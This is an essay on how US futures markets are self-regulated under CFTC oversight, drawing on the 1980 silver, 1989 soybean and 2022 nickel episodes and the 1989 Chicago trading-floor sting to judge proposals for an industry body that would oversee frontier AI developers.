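# Core principles and self-regulatory bodies in US commodity markets as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

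## How US futures markets are supervised

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a government agency, has supervised US commodity futures markets since 1975. Congress writes many of an exchange's duties as core principles, which are short statements of an outcome that leave the exchange reasonable discretion over how to reach it. The exchanges and an industry body, the National Futures Association (NFA), then write the detailed rules, look for members who break them and impose penalties. Private bodies that make and enforce rules for their own members in this way, under a government agency's supervision, are called self-regulatory organisations (SROs).

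Proposals published in 2026 would create a similar body for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Futures markets have a long record, including scandals, that can help in judging this idea, but that record is hard to understand without some knowledge of how futures trading works.

### A futures trade and the money behind it

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of a commodity on a future date, at a price the two sides agree on today. Futures contracts trade on an exchange, which sets every term except the price. *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act* (Johnson, 1976) describes how the exchange's rulebook fixes the quantity, grade, place of delivery and month. Most traders never take delivery; they exit by making an equal and opposite trade, and keep or pay the difference between the two prices. *Futures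 Market Basics*, the CFTC's guide for the public, divides traders into hedgers, who want protection from price changes, and speculators, who try to profit from them.

Suppose a feed mill will need corn in March 2027 and worries that the price will rise. On 17 July 2026, according to Barchart's *Corn Mar '27 (ZCH27)*, a market-data page, corn for that month stood at $4.83 a bushel. One contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the mill is committing itself to corn worth $24,150. It does not pay that sum. It gives its broker a deposit, the initial margin, of $990, or about 4 per cent of the contract's value. (The usual range is 3 to 12 per cent, according to CME Group's *Margin*, an explainer from the company that owns the Chicago Board of Trade, where corn trades.)

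At the end of each trading day the broker adds the day's gain to the mill's account or takes the day's loss out of it. The balance must stay above a floor, the maintenance margin, which for this contract is $900. If it falls through the floor, CME Group explains, the mill has to bring it all the way back to the initial $990. With invented prices after the first day, the account might run like this:

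| Day | Price per bushel | Gain or loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $4.83 | none | $990 |
| Next day | $4.82 | −$50 | $940 |
| Day after | $4.80 | −$100 | $840, then $990 once the mill pays in $150 |
| Exit, some weeks later | $4.93 | +$650 | $1,640 |

The mill has paid in $1,140 and takes out $1,640. The $500 gain, or ten cents a bushel, roughly covers the extra cost of buying real corn from its usual supplier. Someone who sold at $4.83 and held on would have lost the same $500, though if the seller was a farmer, the crop in the barn is now worth more.

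Neither side has to trust the other, because a clearing house becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. It guarantees payment and each day collects from the losers to pay the winners. Johnson pointed out that this cuts the risk of default to a single day's price change. That change can still exceed the mill's whole deposit, since Barchart's *Corn Dec '26 (ZCZ26)* lists corn's ordinary daily limit as 30 cents a bushel, or $1,500 a contract.

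A broker, legally called a futures commission merchant, stands between the customer and the clearing house. It holds customers' deposits and passes margin on toward the clearing house, and federal law requires it to keep customers' money apart from its own. In the speech *The Next Era Of American Markets Leadership*, CFTC chairman Selig (2026) counted fewer than 50 of these firms, down from roughly 90 in 2007.

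Supervisors have to watch for traders who cheat each other, for instance by manipulating a price, and for brokers who steal customers' deposits. Cheating shows up in trading records and theft in bank balances, so a supervisor who watches one closely may know very little about the other.

### Who watches whom

The exchanges are closest to the trading, and each polices its own market. CME Group alone owns four of them. Clearing houses also have self-regulatory duties. The NFA covers the firms that deal with customers, whether or not they belong to an exchange. In *Self-Regulation in the Derivatives Markets*, written while he was CFTC chairman, Tarbert traces the NFA to the 1970s, when brokers, fund operators and advisers who belonged to no exchange came into closer contact with the public, leaving a gap in supervision. The *Testimony of Thomas W. Sexton*, a 2025 statement to Congress by the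 NFA's president, puts its membership at about 2,850 firms and 38,000 individuals. The industry funds the NFA, and the CFTC requires registered firms to join.

The CFTC supervises both the exchanges and the NFA, which are at the same level, though people speak of the system as having three layers. The CFTC says it monitors activity on exchanges directly to detect and prosecute abusive trading. Much of its other work is overseeing the self-regulators, notably through rule enforcement reviews, in which its staff examine how well an exchange enforces its own rules.

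Congress and the industry built all this in stages, which the CFTC sets out in its official history:

- 1922: the Grain Futures Act confined grain futures to federally approved exchanges and made those exchanges responsible for preventing manipulation.
- 1936: the Commodity Exchange Act added other farm products and made brokers separate customers' money.
- 1974: Congress created the CFTC and gave it authority over futures in all commodities.
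- 1982: the NFA began work.
- 2000: the Commodity Futures Modernization Act reorganised the law around core principles.
- 2010: the Dodd–Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, brought in swaps, a class of privately negotiated contracts that had largely escaped regulation.

Senator Philip Hart raised the obvious objection to self-regulation in 1973, when he told the Senate, in a speech that Tarbert quotes, "It is difficult to act both as the law enforcer and the accused." Congress still left exchanges with the first responsibility for supervision, and the debate over margin shows why. Hart accepted that exchanges knew more about margin than a federal agency did. But an exchange might set it too low, because small deposits attract trade and exchanges earn money from trade. Hart therefore wanted exchanges to set margin first and the government to be able to change it when it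 was too low.

Accounts differ on how often the CFTC steps in. Tarbert described a "mutually reinforcing system" of private regulation and federal oversight. Fischer (2016), in *Dodd–Frank's Failure to Address CFTC Oversight of Self-Regulatory Organization Rulemaking*, argued that the CFTC had been hands-off since its formation, and that Dodd–Frank gave it more to do while making it rely more on the SROs. Both nonetheless describe an agency that relies on private bodies to look into misconduct first. One of Tarbert's sources, from a 1982 Senate hearing, attributed this reliance partly to the "limited resources" that Congress had allotted to the commission.

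### Principles, rules and delegation

Under rules-based regulation, lawmakers prescribe the act: do this, in this way, by this date. Under principles-based regulation they prescribe the result and let the regulated body choose the means. Record-keeping shows the difference. The 1922 act told exchanges to keep a record of every grain transaction, with prescribed details, in permanent form, for three years, open to inspection by two government departments. That is a rule. The same duty as a principle might read: "An exchange shall keep records from which an investigator can reconstruct any trade." (Records that good, showing the time, order and parties of each transaction, form what the industry calls an audit trail.)

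A junior inspector can check compliance with the rule by seeing whether the record from two years ago is in the cabinet. But if the rule's list of required details omits the time of each trade, an exchange could comply fully and still leave an investigator without the information needed. The principle covers that omission, and it still applies when exchanges move from paper cards to computers, without Congress having to change the law. Its weakness is that the exchange and the agency can disagree about whether the records are good enough, and the exchange carries on as before until someone settles the question.

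Few laws consist only of exact rules or only of broad principles. The 1922 act contained both an exact record-keeping rule and a very broad duty to prevent the manipulation of prices. A single requirement can also combine the two. According to the CFTC's short 2008 version of the core principles for clearing houses, they must keep records for a fixed term of five years, but the form of those records is left open as long as it is acceptable to the agency.

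How lawmakers write a duty is a separate matter from delegation, which concerns who enforces it. Futures law has combined core principles with private enforcement since 2000, but delegation can also accompany quite detailed rules. It did in 1859, when Illinois gave the Chicago Board of Trade authority over its members, along with standard grades of grain and inspectors whose decisions bound everyone.

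Government can also keep enforcement for itself, whether the law sets specific rules or broad principles. In 1977 the CFTC went to court to make seven members of the Hunt family of Dallas, and a related company, cut soybean holdings that exceeded a limit of three million bushels, according to the agency's history of the 1970s. That limit was a specific numerical rule. The ban on manipulation is much broader, and the CFTC enforces it directly too. BP's North American products company agreed in 2007 to pay $303 million to settle charges over propane, according to the CFTC.

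In the futures cases, it matters whether a failure came from how the rules were written or from who enforced them. A more detailed statute will not help if an exchange overlooks cheating because the cheats are its own members. If a duty is too vague for anyone to prove a breach, the problem will remain even if a government agency takes over enforcement. Congress can make these two choices separately for AI developers. It could give them broad duties and have federal staff enforce them, or it could let an industry body enforce a long, detailed set of technical rules.

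Delegation can also discourage exchanges from writing rules, as Johnson documented. In 1968 Congress authorised the government to act against exchanges that failed to enforce certain of their own rules, and some courts then inferred that private parties could sue for damages. A House committee later heard that lawyers were advising exchanges to cut back their fair-trading rules. An exchange with fewer rules had fewer that it could be penalised or sued for not enforcing. Any law that held AI developers to safety policies they wrote themselves would give them the same reason to cut back those policies.

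### Surveillance, discipline and capture

Whether a self-regulator works is really three questions, and a body can do well on one of them while failing another.

Surveillance is the routine collection and checking of evidence by which an overseer finds misconduct. Since 1923, for example, firms that clear trades have had to report daily the positions of every trader above a certain size. Surveillance succeeds when the overseer's own data gives the first warning, early enough to limit the damage. It fails when the overseer first learns of misconduct from a bankruptcy, an informant or the police, and the failure is worse if the evidence was already in the overseer's files. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that there is no misconduct. Sexton told Congress that customer complaints and arbitration claims were near all-time lows, which is what one would expect if brokers were honest, but also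 if customers were being deceived by convincing false statements.

Discipline covers investigating, charging and sanctioning members. Good evidence of effective discipline would be penalties that exceed the profit from the offence, fall on powerful members as well as marginal ones, and come soon enough for others to notice. Token fines count against an SRO, as does a pattern of government prosecutors bringing cases that the SRO could have brought years earlier. The number of cases is harder to interpret because the NFA and the CFTC deliberately avoid duplicating each other's enforcement work, so the absence of an NFA case may only mean that the CFTC took it.

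Capture occurs when an overseer bends its rules or enforcement towards the interests of those it oversees. It is the hardest of the three to establish, because a lenient decision may also be the right one. The strongest evidence comes from decisions with money at stake, and includes whether the people voting stood to gain and whether a rule that was expensive for members survived their complaints. The make-up of the board also matters. In 2007, as exchanges turned from member-owned bodies into for-profit companies, the CFTC issued guidance calling for more public representatives on their boards.

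Government supervisors can also give in to outside pressure. In February 1927 the Secretary of Agriculture suspended those daily reports on large traders after complaints that they scared off big speculators who would have pushed grain prices up. Officials then found that the reports had not had this effect. In October 1932 the Secretary suspended them again over similar complaints, and corn, wheat and oat futures fell to record lows before the reports returned the following July. Some of the pressure may well have come from farmers, who wanted higher prices, in which case it was ordinary politics more than capture by traders. Either way, the government, rather than an SRO, cut off the market's main source of surveillance data twice in six years.

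### Why the model appeals for frontier AI

One attraction of self-regulation is access to expertise. Knowledge of how frontier models behave sits largely inside the companies that build them, and a new federal office would struggle to hire enough people who have it. Swaps posed a comparable problem in 2010. By Sexton's account, the NFA had little or no experience of them before Dodd–Frank, yet it built an oversight programme with help from the CFTC and the dealers, and by 2021 it was approving the mathematical models that dealers use to calculate their capital. That is an encouraging precedent for reviewing AI systems, but the NFA had no special knowledge to begin with, and it learned some of what it needed from the firms whose models it would later judge.

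Speed is another argument for the principles-based approach. Selig warned in March 2026 against smothering innovators with rules written for a different era, and credited the futures statute's principles-based approach with letting firms innovate quickly in *Keynote Remarks At ISDA Annual General Meeting* (Selig, 2026). This is a good argument in the case of AI, because a statute that named particular tests or training methods could be out of date within months. But Selig also campaigns for what the same speeches call the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, and although new products are evidence that the approach is flexible, they don't show that it catches misconduct.

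Competition also gives developers a reason not to adopt stricter standards alone, even if they would prefer them, because a developer that holds back a model for further safety testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Sexton defended compulsory NFA membership on similar grounds: if joining were optional, the firms least likely to follow the rules would stay out, or would leave as soon as the NFA began to discipline them. Requiring every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory body would address this problem. But that body would have far fewer members than the NFA, which spreads its costs over thousands of firms. It would get its money, and much of its technical knowledge, from a handful of developers.

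## Exchange boards with money at stake: silver in 1980, soybeans in 1989, nickel in 2022

An exchange whose members dislike being policed might still police them if cheating drove customers away. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge and scholar of law and economics, wrote in 1986 that an exchange which neglects precautions against manipulation "cannot long survive". The economist Craig Pirrong quotes the passage in a survey of the subject and lists many other scholars who took the same view. They argued that traders on such an exchange would trade less or move to one with better rules, and its members would lose business.

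Pirrong (1995), in *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges*, replied that this threat is much weaker than it sounds. He was concerned with the corner or squeeze, in which a buyer of futures (a "long") collects contracts for more of the commodity than the sellers (the "shorts") can cheaply deliver, and then refuses to sell them back. Pirrong (1994), in *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act*, gives an example in which the competitive price is $8 a unit. As shorts bid for supplies from further away, each extra unit costs more to bring in. When that cost reaches $10, a short will pay the long up to $10 to get out of the contract, and the long makes $2 on every unit settled that way. Afterwards the goods that shorts brought in pile up at the delivery point and the price there plunges, which traders call "burying the corpse".

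### Why an exchange might leave a corner alone

Many customers, whom economists call inframarginal, gain so much from hedging that they will put up with an occasional corner. An exchange that tolerates corners loses only the customers who were close to leaving anyway, so its income barely reflects the harm to everyone else.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. An exchange has 1,000 outside hedgers, each paying its members $1,000 a year in commissions. After commissions, hedging is worth $10,000 a year to 950 of them and $500 to the other 50. Corners cost the average hedger $2,000 a year. The members could stop all corners by spending $200,000 a year on enforcement. If they do nothing, the 50 marginal hedgers leave.

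| Per year | Members stop corners | Members do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |
| Cost of enforcement | $200,000 | none |
| Left for members | $800,000 | $950,000 |
| Value of hedging to outsiders | $9,525,000 | $7,600,000 |

Doing nothing makes the members $150,000 better off and costs the outsiders $1,925,000. If some members run corners, part of the outsiders' loss also goes to members.

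A rival exchange with stricter rules could win those unhappy hedgers only if they valued the rules more than the extra cost of trading there. Busy markets are cheaper to trade in, so traders want to be where other traders are, and a new exchange starts with little trading and higher costs.

The members also have a more respectable reason for holding back. Breaking a corner moves a great deal of money from longs to shorts, and the power to do that can be misused. Pirrong's later essay *Exchanges* describes the members' fear that an influential group could overturn a market result it disliked, and that the exchange would lose its reputation for enforcing contracts impartially. Members apparently preferred to tolerate occasional corners, partly because non-members, including people who relied on futures prices without trading, bore much of the cost.

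The history fits this account well. Pirrong examined ten exchanges in the period before laws prohibited manipulation and found that they took few or no measures against it. The Chicago Board of Trade repeatedly rejected proposed rules against corners between 1867 and 1914, when corners were common.

The exchanges could make rules when it suited them. They graded grain, arbitrated disputes and demanded margin, which helped members generally because no trader knew in advance whether he would be the bankrupt or the creditor. *In Defense of Market Self-Regulation* (Keaveny 2005) recounts how the Chicago board also used undercover detectives against members involved in bucket shops. These shops took bets on commodity prices without placing the customer's order on any exchange, so they took business from the board in a way that corners mostly did not.

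Keaveny still thinks self-regulation beats the alternatives, because a government bureaucracy has failings of its own and lacks the exchanges' expertise. Pirrong is also wary of government intervention in a live market. He would fine manipulators heavily afterwards, once the plunge in price has exposed the manipulation. But American authorities have been bad at this. In his survey, written after 2016, he credits the CFTC with only one courtroom victory in a manipulation case.

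After the Grain Futures Act made exchanges responsible for preventing manipulation, the complaint against their boards changed. Those who lost money when a board intervened accused its directors of acting in their own interest.

### Silver, January 1980

The CFTC had gone to court in 1977 over the soybean holdings of the Hunt family of Dallas, and by 1979 the Hunts were buying silver on an enormous scale. The brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt and six others acquired more than 100 million ounces, according to the CFTC's later charges, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1989). The price rose from less than $11 an ounce in September 1979 to a record $50 in mid-January 1980. *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a chronology, records that by mid-December 1979 traders with long positions held contracts for delivery between February and May equal to 3.4 times the free stocks of silver.

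COMEX, the New York exchange at the centre of this trading, adopted Silver Rule 7 on 7 January, limiting deliveries to 500 contracts a month. On 21 January it restricted trading to liquidation, so traders could close existing positions but not open new ones. Longs could then sell only to shorts who wanted to buy. Herbert Hunt later complained, in a statement carried by The New American, of having been "a seller without buyers". By the end of March silver was below $11 again.

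The order helped shorts by letting them close their positions at lower prices. It also relieved metals dealers, who normally hedge the silver they hold by selling futures. When the price rises, the metal gains value and the dealer loses on the futures, but the dealer has to pay margin on the futures at once and collects on the metal only after selling it. Reason's *The Silver Trading Caper* describes dealers facing huge margin calls that their banks were increasingly unwilling to finance.

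Phillip Bloom, a lawyer for a group of longs, told the magazine that many COMEX directors were known to be short hedgers, and Hunt made much the same accusation. Neither man was a neutral witness, but the chronology gives them some support. It describes the January limits as aimed at the Hunts and meant to spare commercial firms, and it reports that commercial shorts faced large losses that their stocks of silver did not cover.

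The Hunts' broker, Bache, which had financed them and stood to lose if silver fell further, also sought a halt. *The $200 Million Subordination*, part of a report by Securities and Exchange Commission staff, records that Bache twice asked COMEX's board in late March, as the price collapsed, not to open the silver market on the 27th. The market opened that day despite the requests.

A New York jury found in 1988 that the Hunts had conspired to corner silver, and in 1989 Bunker Hunt accepted a $10 million fine and a trading ban to settle with the CFTC. These outcomes largely justify COMEX's intervention, but they don't show whether the directors chose this remedy and its timing because their own firms were running out of cash.

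### Soybeans, July 1989

Chicago's 1989 soybean emergency is much better documented than the 1980 silver episode, because Congress asked its auditors to examine it and farmers spent thirteen years suing over it. The Chicago Board of Trade was already under suspicion that summer because an undercover FBI investigation of trading on the city's exchange floors had become public in January.

Ferruzzi, an Italian conglomerate that owned a large American soybean processor, held July contracts for 23 million bushels when warehouses contained an estimated 12 million. According to the Seventh Circuit's decision in the farmers' case, *American Agriculture Movement v. Board of Trade of the City of Chicago* (1992), it controlled nearly 60 per cent of the long side of the futures market and over 60 per cent of the soybeans in places where shorts could deliver. Ferruzzi said it needed the beans for processing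 and export, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ferruzzi to Sue Trade Board* (1989). Pirrong's survey gives good reason to doubt this, because beans obtained by taking delivery cost about 30 cents a bushel more than beans on the cash market, and a merchant who only wanted soybeans would have bought the cheaper ones.

The CFTC and the exchange both saw the problem early. *Chicago Futures Market* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, drew on both bodies' files and found that the CFTC asked Ferruzzi to reduce its position at least ten times from 25 May, and that the exchange contacted the company at least six times. The exchange received Ferruzzi's refusal on 10 July. The next day, after trading had closed, its board voted 16 to 1 to declare an emergency (newspapers reported 17 to 1). Anyone holding more than three million bushels of July contracts, long or short, had to cut the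 position by at least 20 per cent a day, to no more than three million by 18 July and one million by 20 July, when trading in the contract ended. The order, reprinted in the Chicago Board of Trade's *CBOT Pleased With Favorable Court Decision On Soybean Litigation* (2002), covered positions held "for any purpose whatsoever", so traders could not avoid it by claiming to be hedging.

Time's *Ferruzzi's Big Pot of Beans* reported that soybean futures fell 5 per cent in one day. Ferruzzi lost millions of dollars. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, when farmers sued, that those with beans to sell said they had lost money too, and that their organisation blamed the order for a 20 per cent drop. If Ferruzzi had been inflating the price, at least part of what the farmers lost was a windfall.

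The exchange's conflict-of-interest rule required any director who owned or controlled a position in the contract under discussion to leave the room, and GAO confirmed that every such director did. The rule did not cover the positions of directors' employers. A CFTC report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *6 on Board of Trade Tied to Firms With Big Soybean Stakes*, showed that six directors who voted for the order were affiliated with firms whose customers were net short. The largest of these customer positions was 2,235,000 bushels, so each extra dollar per bushel that Ferruzzi could squeeze out of the market would have cost that firm's customers over $2 million. Four of the firms were also short on their own account. The exchange answered that the directors did not know their firms' trading strategies and had no influence over them.

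The CFTC concluded that no director who took part had a conflict, and GAO thought the exchange's rule legally acceptable. I would not put much weight on the first finding, since it relies on the exchange's narrow definition of a conflict. GAO's other check is more persuasive. GAO found that the decision would have been the same if directors had also had to stand aside over their firms' positions in July soybeans. Without the six directors this would have excluded, the vote would have been ten to one, well over the two-thirds that the law required.

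GAO also reported that the exchange opposed a stricter rule then before Congress because it would have left the board without a quorum. If a "direct financial interest" included soybean contracts for other months, or physical soybeans, too many directors would have had to leave, since the people who understood soybeans also dealt in them.

Congress's auditors found that on the day of the vote, the CFTC told Ferruzzi it would no longer accept the firm's processing needs as grounds for exceeding the limit on speculators in the last three days of trading. A CFTC official said that this alone would have forced Ferruzzi to reduce its position substantially. So the CFTC could act without the votes of directors with a stake in the outcome, and it independently reached the same judgment as they did.

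The farmers' lawsuit tested whether traders who vote to move a price can be sued as conspirators. The Seventh Circuit threw out their claims under futures law and state law but let the antitrust claim go ahead. The judges reasoned that an exchange could have immunity if the CFTC had ordered the action or had properly examined and approved it. In this case, the CFTC's staff wrote a favourable report two months later, but the commissioners never voted on it. The court called this acquiescence and noted that nobody could have challenged the CFTC's silence in court.

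In October 2002 Judge Wayne Andersen ended the trial in the exchange's favour without sending the case to the jury. Sanner (2002), one of the farmers who had sued, said in *Judge's ruling raises more questions and brings promises of appeal* that they would appeal. The exchange's chairman, Neubauer (2002), celebrated the ruling in *CBOT Chairman Neubauer Letter To Members On Ferruzzi*, which quotes the judge at length. Andersen said that doing nothing would have been "the less difficult course" for the exchange and the CFTC, but that "damage, perhaps lasting damage" could then have spread from farmers through processors to consumers.

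The exchange's strongest argument was about timing, and on these facts it is a good one. Only nine days of trading remained, the exchange had already tried persuasion, and its order gave Ferruzzi several days to sell. An earlier order might have cost less, but by the exchange's account, persuasion did not clearly fail until 10 July.

### Nickel, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had far less time to act and used a harsher remedy. Tsingshan, a Chinese nickel and steel producer, had built up a huge short position, mostly through private bank contracts that the exchange could not see. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed the price up, short sellers rushed to buy. Nickel closed at about $48,000 a tonne on 7 March and passed $100,000 before dawn the next day.

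The exchange suspended trading at 8.15 that morning and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, about $12 billion worth. Anyone who had sold at $80,000 during the night lost the sale. The hedge fund Elliott said the cancellation had cost it about $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street put its own loss at about $15 million. The cancellation spared Tsingshan and other shorts margin calls calculated at the night's prices. It also protected their brokers, who would have had to pay if their customers could not.

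Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, made the decision after consulting colleagues, without a vote by a board of traders. But the LME had belonged since 2012 to Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, a listed company, and it earned fees from the brokers whose survival was in doubt. Its sister company, the clearing house, guaranteed their trades. The LME argued in its defence that at the overnight prices the clearing house would have had to demand nearly $20 billion of margin, several brokers would have defaulted, and their losses would have spread to the other brokers.

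Elliott and Jane Street sued. The High Court in London rejected their claims in November 2023, holding that the exchange had the power to cancel trades in a disorderly market and had used it lawfully. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024.

In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, nevertheless fined the LME £9.2 million for failings in the hours before the suspension. It was the first fine the FCA had imposed on a British exchange. Relatively junior staff had been running the market overnight without adequate crisis training or a reliable way to involve senior staff. As the price rose, they suspended the automatic price bands meant to slow it. The LME may well have been right that it had no good options left by morning, but the FCA's findings suggest it would have had some if it had been better prepared during the night.

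### From members' clubs to shareholder companies

Shareholders owned the LME in 2022, whereas traders had owned COMEX in 1980 and the Chicago Board of Trade in 1989. Most big exchanges moved from trader to shareholder ownership, a change called demutualisation, from the 1990s onwards. Pirrong attributes this to electronic trading. Brokers and traders with very different businesses had shared a trading floor, and they protected themselves from each other by running the exchange as a non-profit club with many committees. Electronic trading made many of these brokers and traders unnecessary and let anyone with a screen compete.

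It also changed decision-makers' incentives. A Chicago director's firm might have been short soybeans. An executive at a shareholder-owned exchange usually has no position in the contract, and cares about trading volume, the cost of surveillance and the goodwill of the largest customers. The company earns its fee whichever side wins, which removes the worst feature of the older boards. But the position of Pirrong's inframarginal customers is unchanged, and a company can count enforcement as an expense.

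Scholars disagree about the net effect of demutualisation. Posnick, in *A Merry-Go-Round of Metal and Manipulation*, argues that exchanges never bore the full cost of manipulation and that demutualisation made this worse. He wants a separate body to write their rules, modelled on the one that sets American accounting standards. The model in Reiffen and Robe (2008), *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, implies that in many circumstances an exchange run for shareholders has more reason to punish brokers who cheat customers, because the brokers no longer own it. Both could be right, because cheating by brokers takes money from customers whose trading brings in fees, while a successful corner may increase the exchange's fees.

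The CFTC's 2007 guidance on exchange boards took the form of acceptable practices, which describe one way of meeting a core principle that the agency will accept as compliance. The core principle told exchanges to minimise conflicts of interest. The guidance suggested three things:

- At least 35 per cent of the board should be public directors, people with no material relationship with the exchange.
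- A regulatory oversight committee, made up only of public directors, should supervise the exchange's surveillance and discipline, including the budget and the chief regulatory officer.
- Disciplinary panels should include at least one member of the public.

The committee is probably the most useful of these, because cutting a surveillance department's budget is an easy way to weaken it and attracts little attention. The 35 per cent share gives public directors only enough votes to block an emergency order. In a vote like the one in 1989, with 17 directors voting and a two-thirds majority required, six would be public directors and an order would need 12 votes. The six could block an order that served the other eleven, but could not pass one that the other eleven opposed. Public directors in that proportion therefore protect against self-interested action but not against inaction, which is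 how Pirrong's ten exchanges mostly failed.

### Who could halt an AI model

A frontier developer can stop its own model, but it has the most to lose by doing so. Congress could also give that power to a federal agency, an industry body, or both, as it did for futures. An order might end a training run, withdraw a model from customers, or block one use of it. If anyone can download and run the model, it may be too late to withdraw it or block a use. The soybean order is a helpful precedent because it was gradual and its terms were public. An AI order could likewise restrict a dangerous capability first and withdraw the whole model only if that failed.

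Suppose five developers sit on an industry body's board, and its staff want to withdraw a model that earns one of them $1 billion a month. If customers move 80 per cent of that spending to the other four, each rival gains an average of $200 million a month during the halt, and the four can outvote the fifth. In Chicago only some directors' firms were short, but here every rival would gain. The four might also have an honest reason to vote for the halt, since a disaster at one developer could bring tougher laws for all of them, and outsiders could not tell which motive had decided the vote.

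If the danger lay in a training technique that all five use, a halt would cost every member money, and outsiders would bear most of the risk of carrying on. The five directors could then be too slow to stop themselves, although the same directors could be too quick to stop a competitor. The Chicago Board of Trade was in a very similar position in the age of corners.

A recusal rule would not solve this. The Chicago Board of Trade could exclude directors who held July soybeans and still have enough left to decide, but in a group of five AI developers, all compete with one another. Some also own part of a competitor, as Google does of Anthropic. Excluding all of them would leave only the public directors, so it would be simpler to give the decision to people with no stake in it and have the developers' engineers appear as witnesses. This makes board composition very important in the 2026 proposals.

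Antitrust law supports the same conclusion. Four companies that vote to take a fifth's product off the market look like a cartel, and after the Seventh Circuit's decision they could not rely on a regulator's silence to protect them. Unless Congress granted them immunity, they would want the supervising agency to examine and formally approve each order, in a decision the halted developer could challenge in court. The order could still take effect immediately, but the agency would have to confirm or lift it within days. Forcing developers to obey would also require a law. Pirrong's essay on exchanges describes how the Chicago Board of Trade tried to discipline grain-elevator owners in the 1860s. Its only sanction was expulsion, and the owners made more from their abuses than membership was worth, so the board eventually asked the Illinois legislature to regulate them.

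Pirrong's preference for punishment after the event is harder to apply to AI developers. In his 1994 article, he says it works best when an offence is easy to detect afterwards, the offender knows it is an offence and can pay for the harm, and trials are cheap. A developer that deceived its customers might meet those conditions. A developer whose model helped somebody cause mass deaths could not pay for the harm, so his criteria favour prevention in that case. But if overseers successfully halt a model, much of the evidence that would justify the halt never appears, because the model never does what they feared. The soybean farmers and the Chicago Board of Trade were still arguing in 2002 about a squeeze that the exchange had stopped in 1989.

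## The 1989 Chicago trading-floor investigation

When the Chicago Board of Trade broke up Ferruzzi's soybean position in July 1989, the FBI had already planted an undercover agent among the exchange's soybean traders. The FBI was looking for a more routine abuse than a squeeze, in which brokers gave customers slightly worse prices than the market offered and shared the gain with friends. The exchange had a duty to catch this itself, using its records of every trade. But the traders wrote most of those records, and seven years later the exchanges were still struggling to make them reliable.

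### How a broker could cheat a customer

In 1989 nearly all American futures trading took place by open outcry. Traders stood in a tiered ring called a pit, shouting and signalling bids and offers that anyone there could accept. "Locals" traded for themselves, while brokers filled customers' orders. Many people did both on the same day, a practice called dual trading.

In a March 1989 report, GAO traced the path of a customer's order. The brokerage firm wrote a ticket, stamped the time on it and passed the order to a booth on the exchange floor, where a clerk stamped a second ticket. A runner took that ticket to the broker, or the clerk signalled the order by hand. After making the trade, the broker wrote the price on the ticket and sent it back to the booth for another stamp. Nobody recorded when the broker received the order, and in Chicago only the traders recorded the time of the trade.

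In *United States v. Ashman*, the soybean traders' appeal, Chief Judge Bauer (1992) explained how brokers used this gap. Brokers had to cover any loss caused by their mistakes on customers' orders. Some got a friendly local to take the loss instead, then repaid the local later with rigged trades. Traders in the pit called these locals "bagmen".

This example of a repayment uses invented prices but the size and profit of a real trade in that case. A broker holds two customer orders to trade at the close, one to sell 30,000 bushels of soybeans and one to buy 30,000. After trading ends, the exchange posts the range of prices from the final moments, $7.10 to $7.12. The broker then records that the local bought from the selling customer at $7.10 and sold to the buying customer at $7.11. The local makes $300 with no risk. If both orders had traded at $7.11, the selling customer would have received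 that $300.

Neither customer would notice anything wrong. Both prices are inside the posted range, and the clearing house finds a matching buyer for every sale. The records do not show that the broker chose the prices after the close and never offered either order to the pit. Timestamps from a clock outside the traders' control could have exposed this.

Traders on the Chicago exchanges marked each trade with a letter for the half-hour in which it happened, and a computer estimated the minute from that letter, the stamps on the tickets and other clues. The CFTC had required times to the nearest minute since 1986, but a busy minute could contain hundreds of trades. GAO's *Futures Markets*, published in September 1989, found another weakness. Exchanges checked their trade times largely against the record of price changes, so a cheat who copied a genuine price from a few minutes earlier could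 pass the check. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange said it could verify 84 per cent of its trade times, but GAO considered that figure unreliable for this reason. The Chicago Board of Trade had no method for checking its trade times.

### The undercover operation and the trials

The FBI began the first of two undercover operations at the Chicago exchanges in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sting in Chicago Shows FBI’s New Skill at Cracking ‘Crime in Suites’*. Archer-Daniels-Midland, a large agricultural company, had complained to the government about how the exchanges operated, and it helped train the agents. The FBI gave the agents false names and careers, expensive apartments and memberships of fashionable health clubs. One agent claimed a degree from a college that had no record of him under his false name, but apparently nobody at the exchanges checked. The agents worked beside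 the traders for months and recorded their conversations.

The operation became public in January 1989, and in August the Justice Department indicted 46 floor participants. They came from the soybean and Treasury bond pits at the Board of Trade and the yen and Swiss franc pits at the Mercantile Exchange. GAO noted the same types of alleged abuse in all four pits. The soybean indictment charged eighteen traders and a clerk on 534 counts, according to a ruling by District Judge Marovich.

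Several of the 46 pleaded guilty, and by September eight had settled with the CFTC and agreed never to trade futures again. The trials were harder for prosecutors. In the first, which concerned the Swiss franc pit, jurors had to decide whether the tapes recorded fraud or "just side-chatter", as the Los Angeles Times' *Agent’s Tapes Key in Commodities Case* put it. Prosecutors won what the Los Angeles Times' *Soybean Traders Sentenced* (1991) called their "first major victory" in January 1991, when a jury convicted all ten soybean defendants of at least some charges after a trial of almost three months and a month of deliberation. Three others had pleaded guilty and testified against them. The sentences ran from probation to 37 months in prison.

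Critics thought prosecutors had turned breaches of exchange rules into federal crimes. Reason's *Prosecution* cited "curb trading", or trading just after the close, which it said could help customers and had been legal at New York exchanges. The appeal court accepted a narrow version of this complaint. On some days during the 1988 drought, soybean prices rose by the exchange's daily limit, and all trading then took place at that price. The court reversed six fraud counts over trades on such days, because an honest broker could not have got the customer a better price. It upheld most of the other convictions, reasoning that brokers who picked prices in private had denied customers the chance of a better one.

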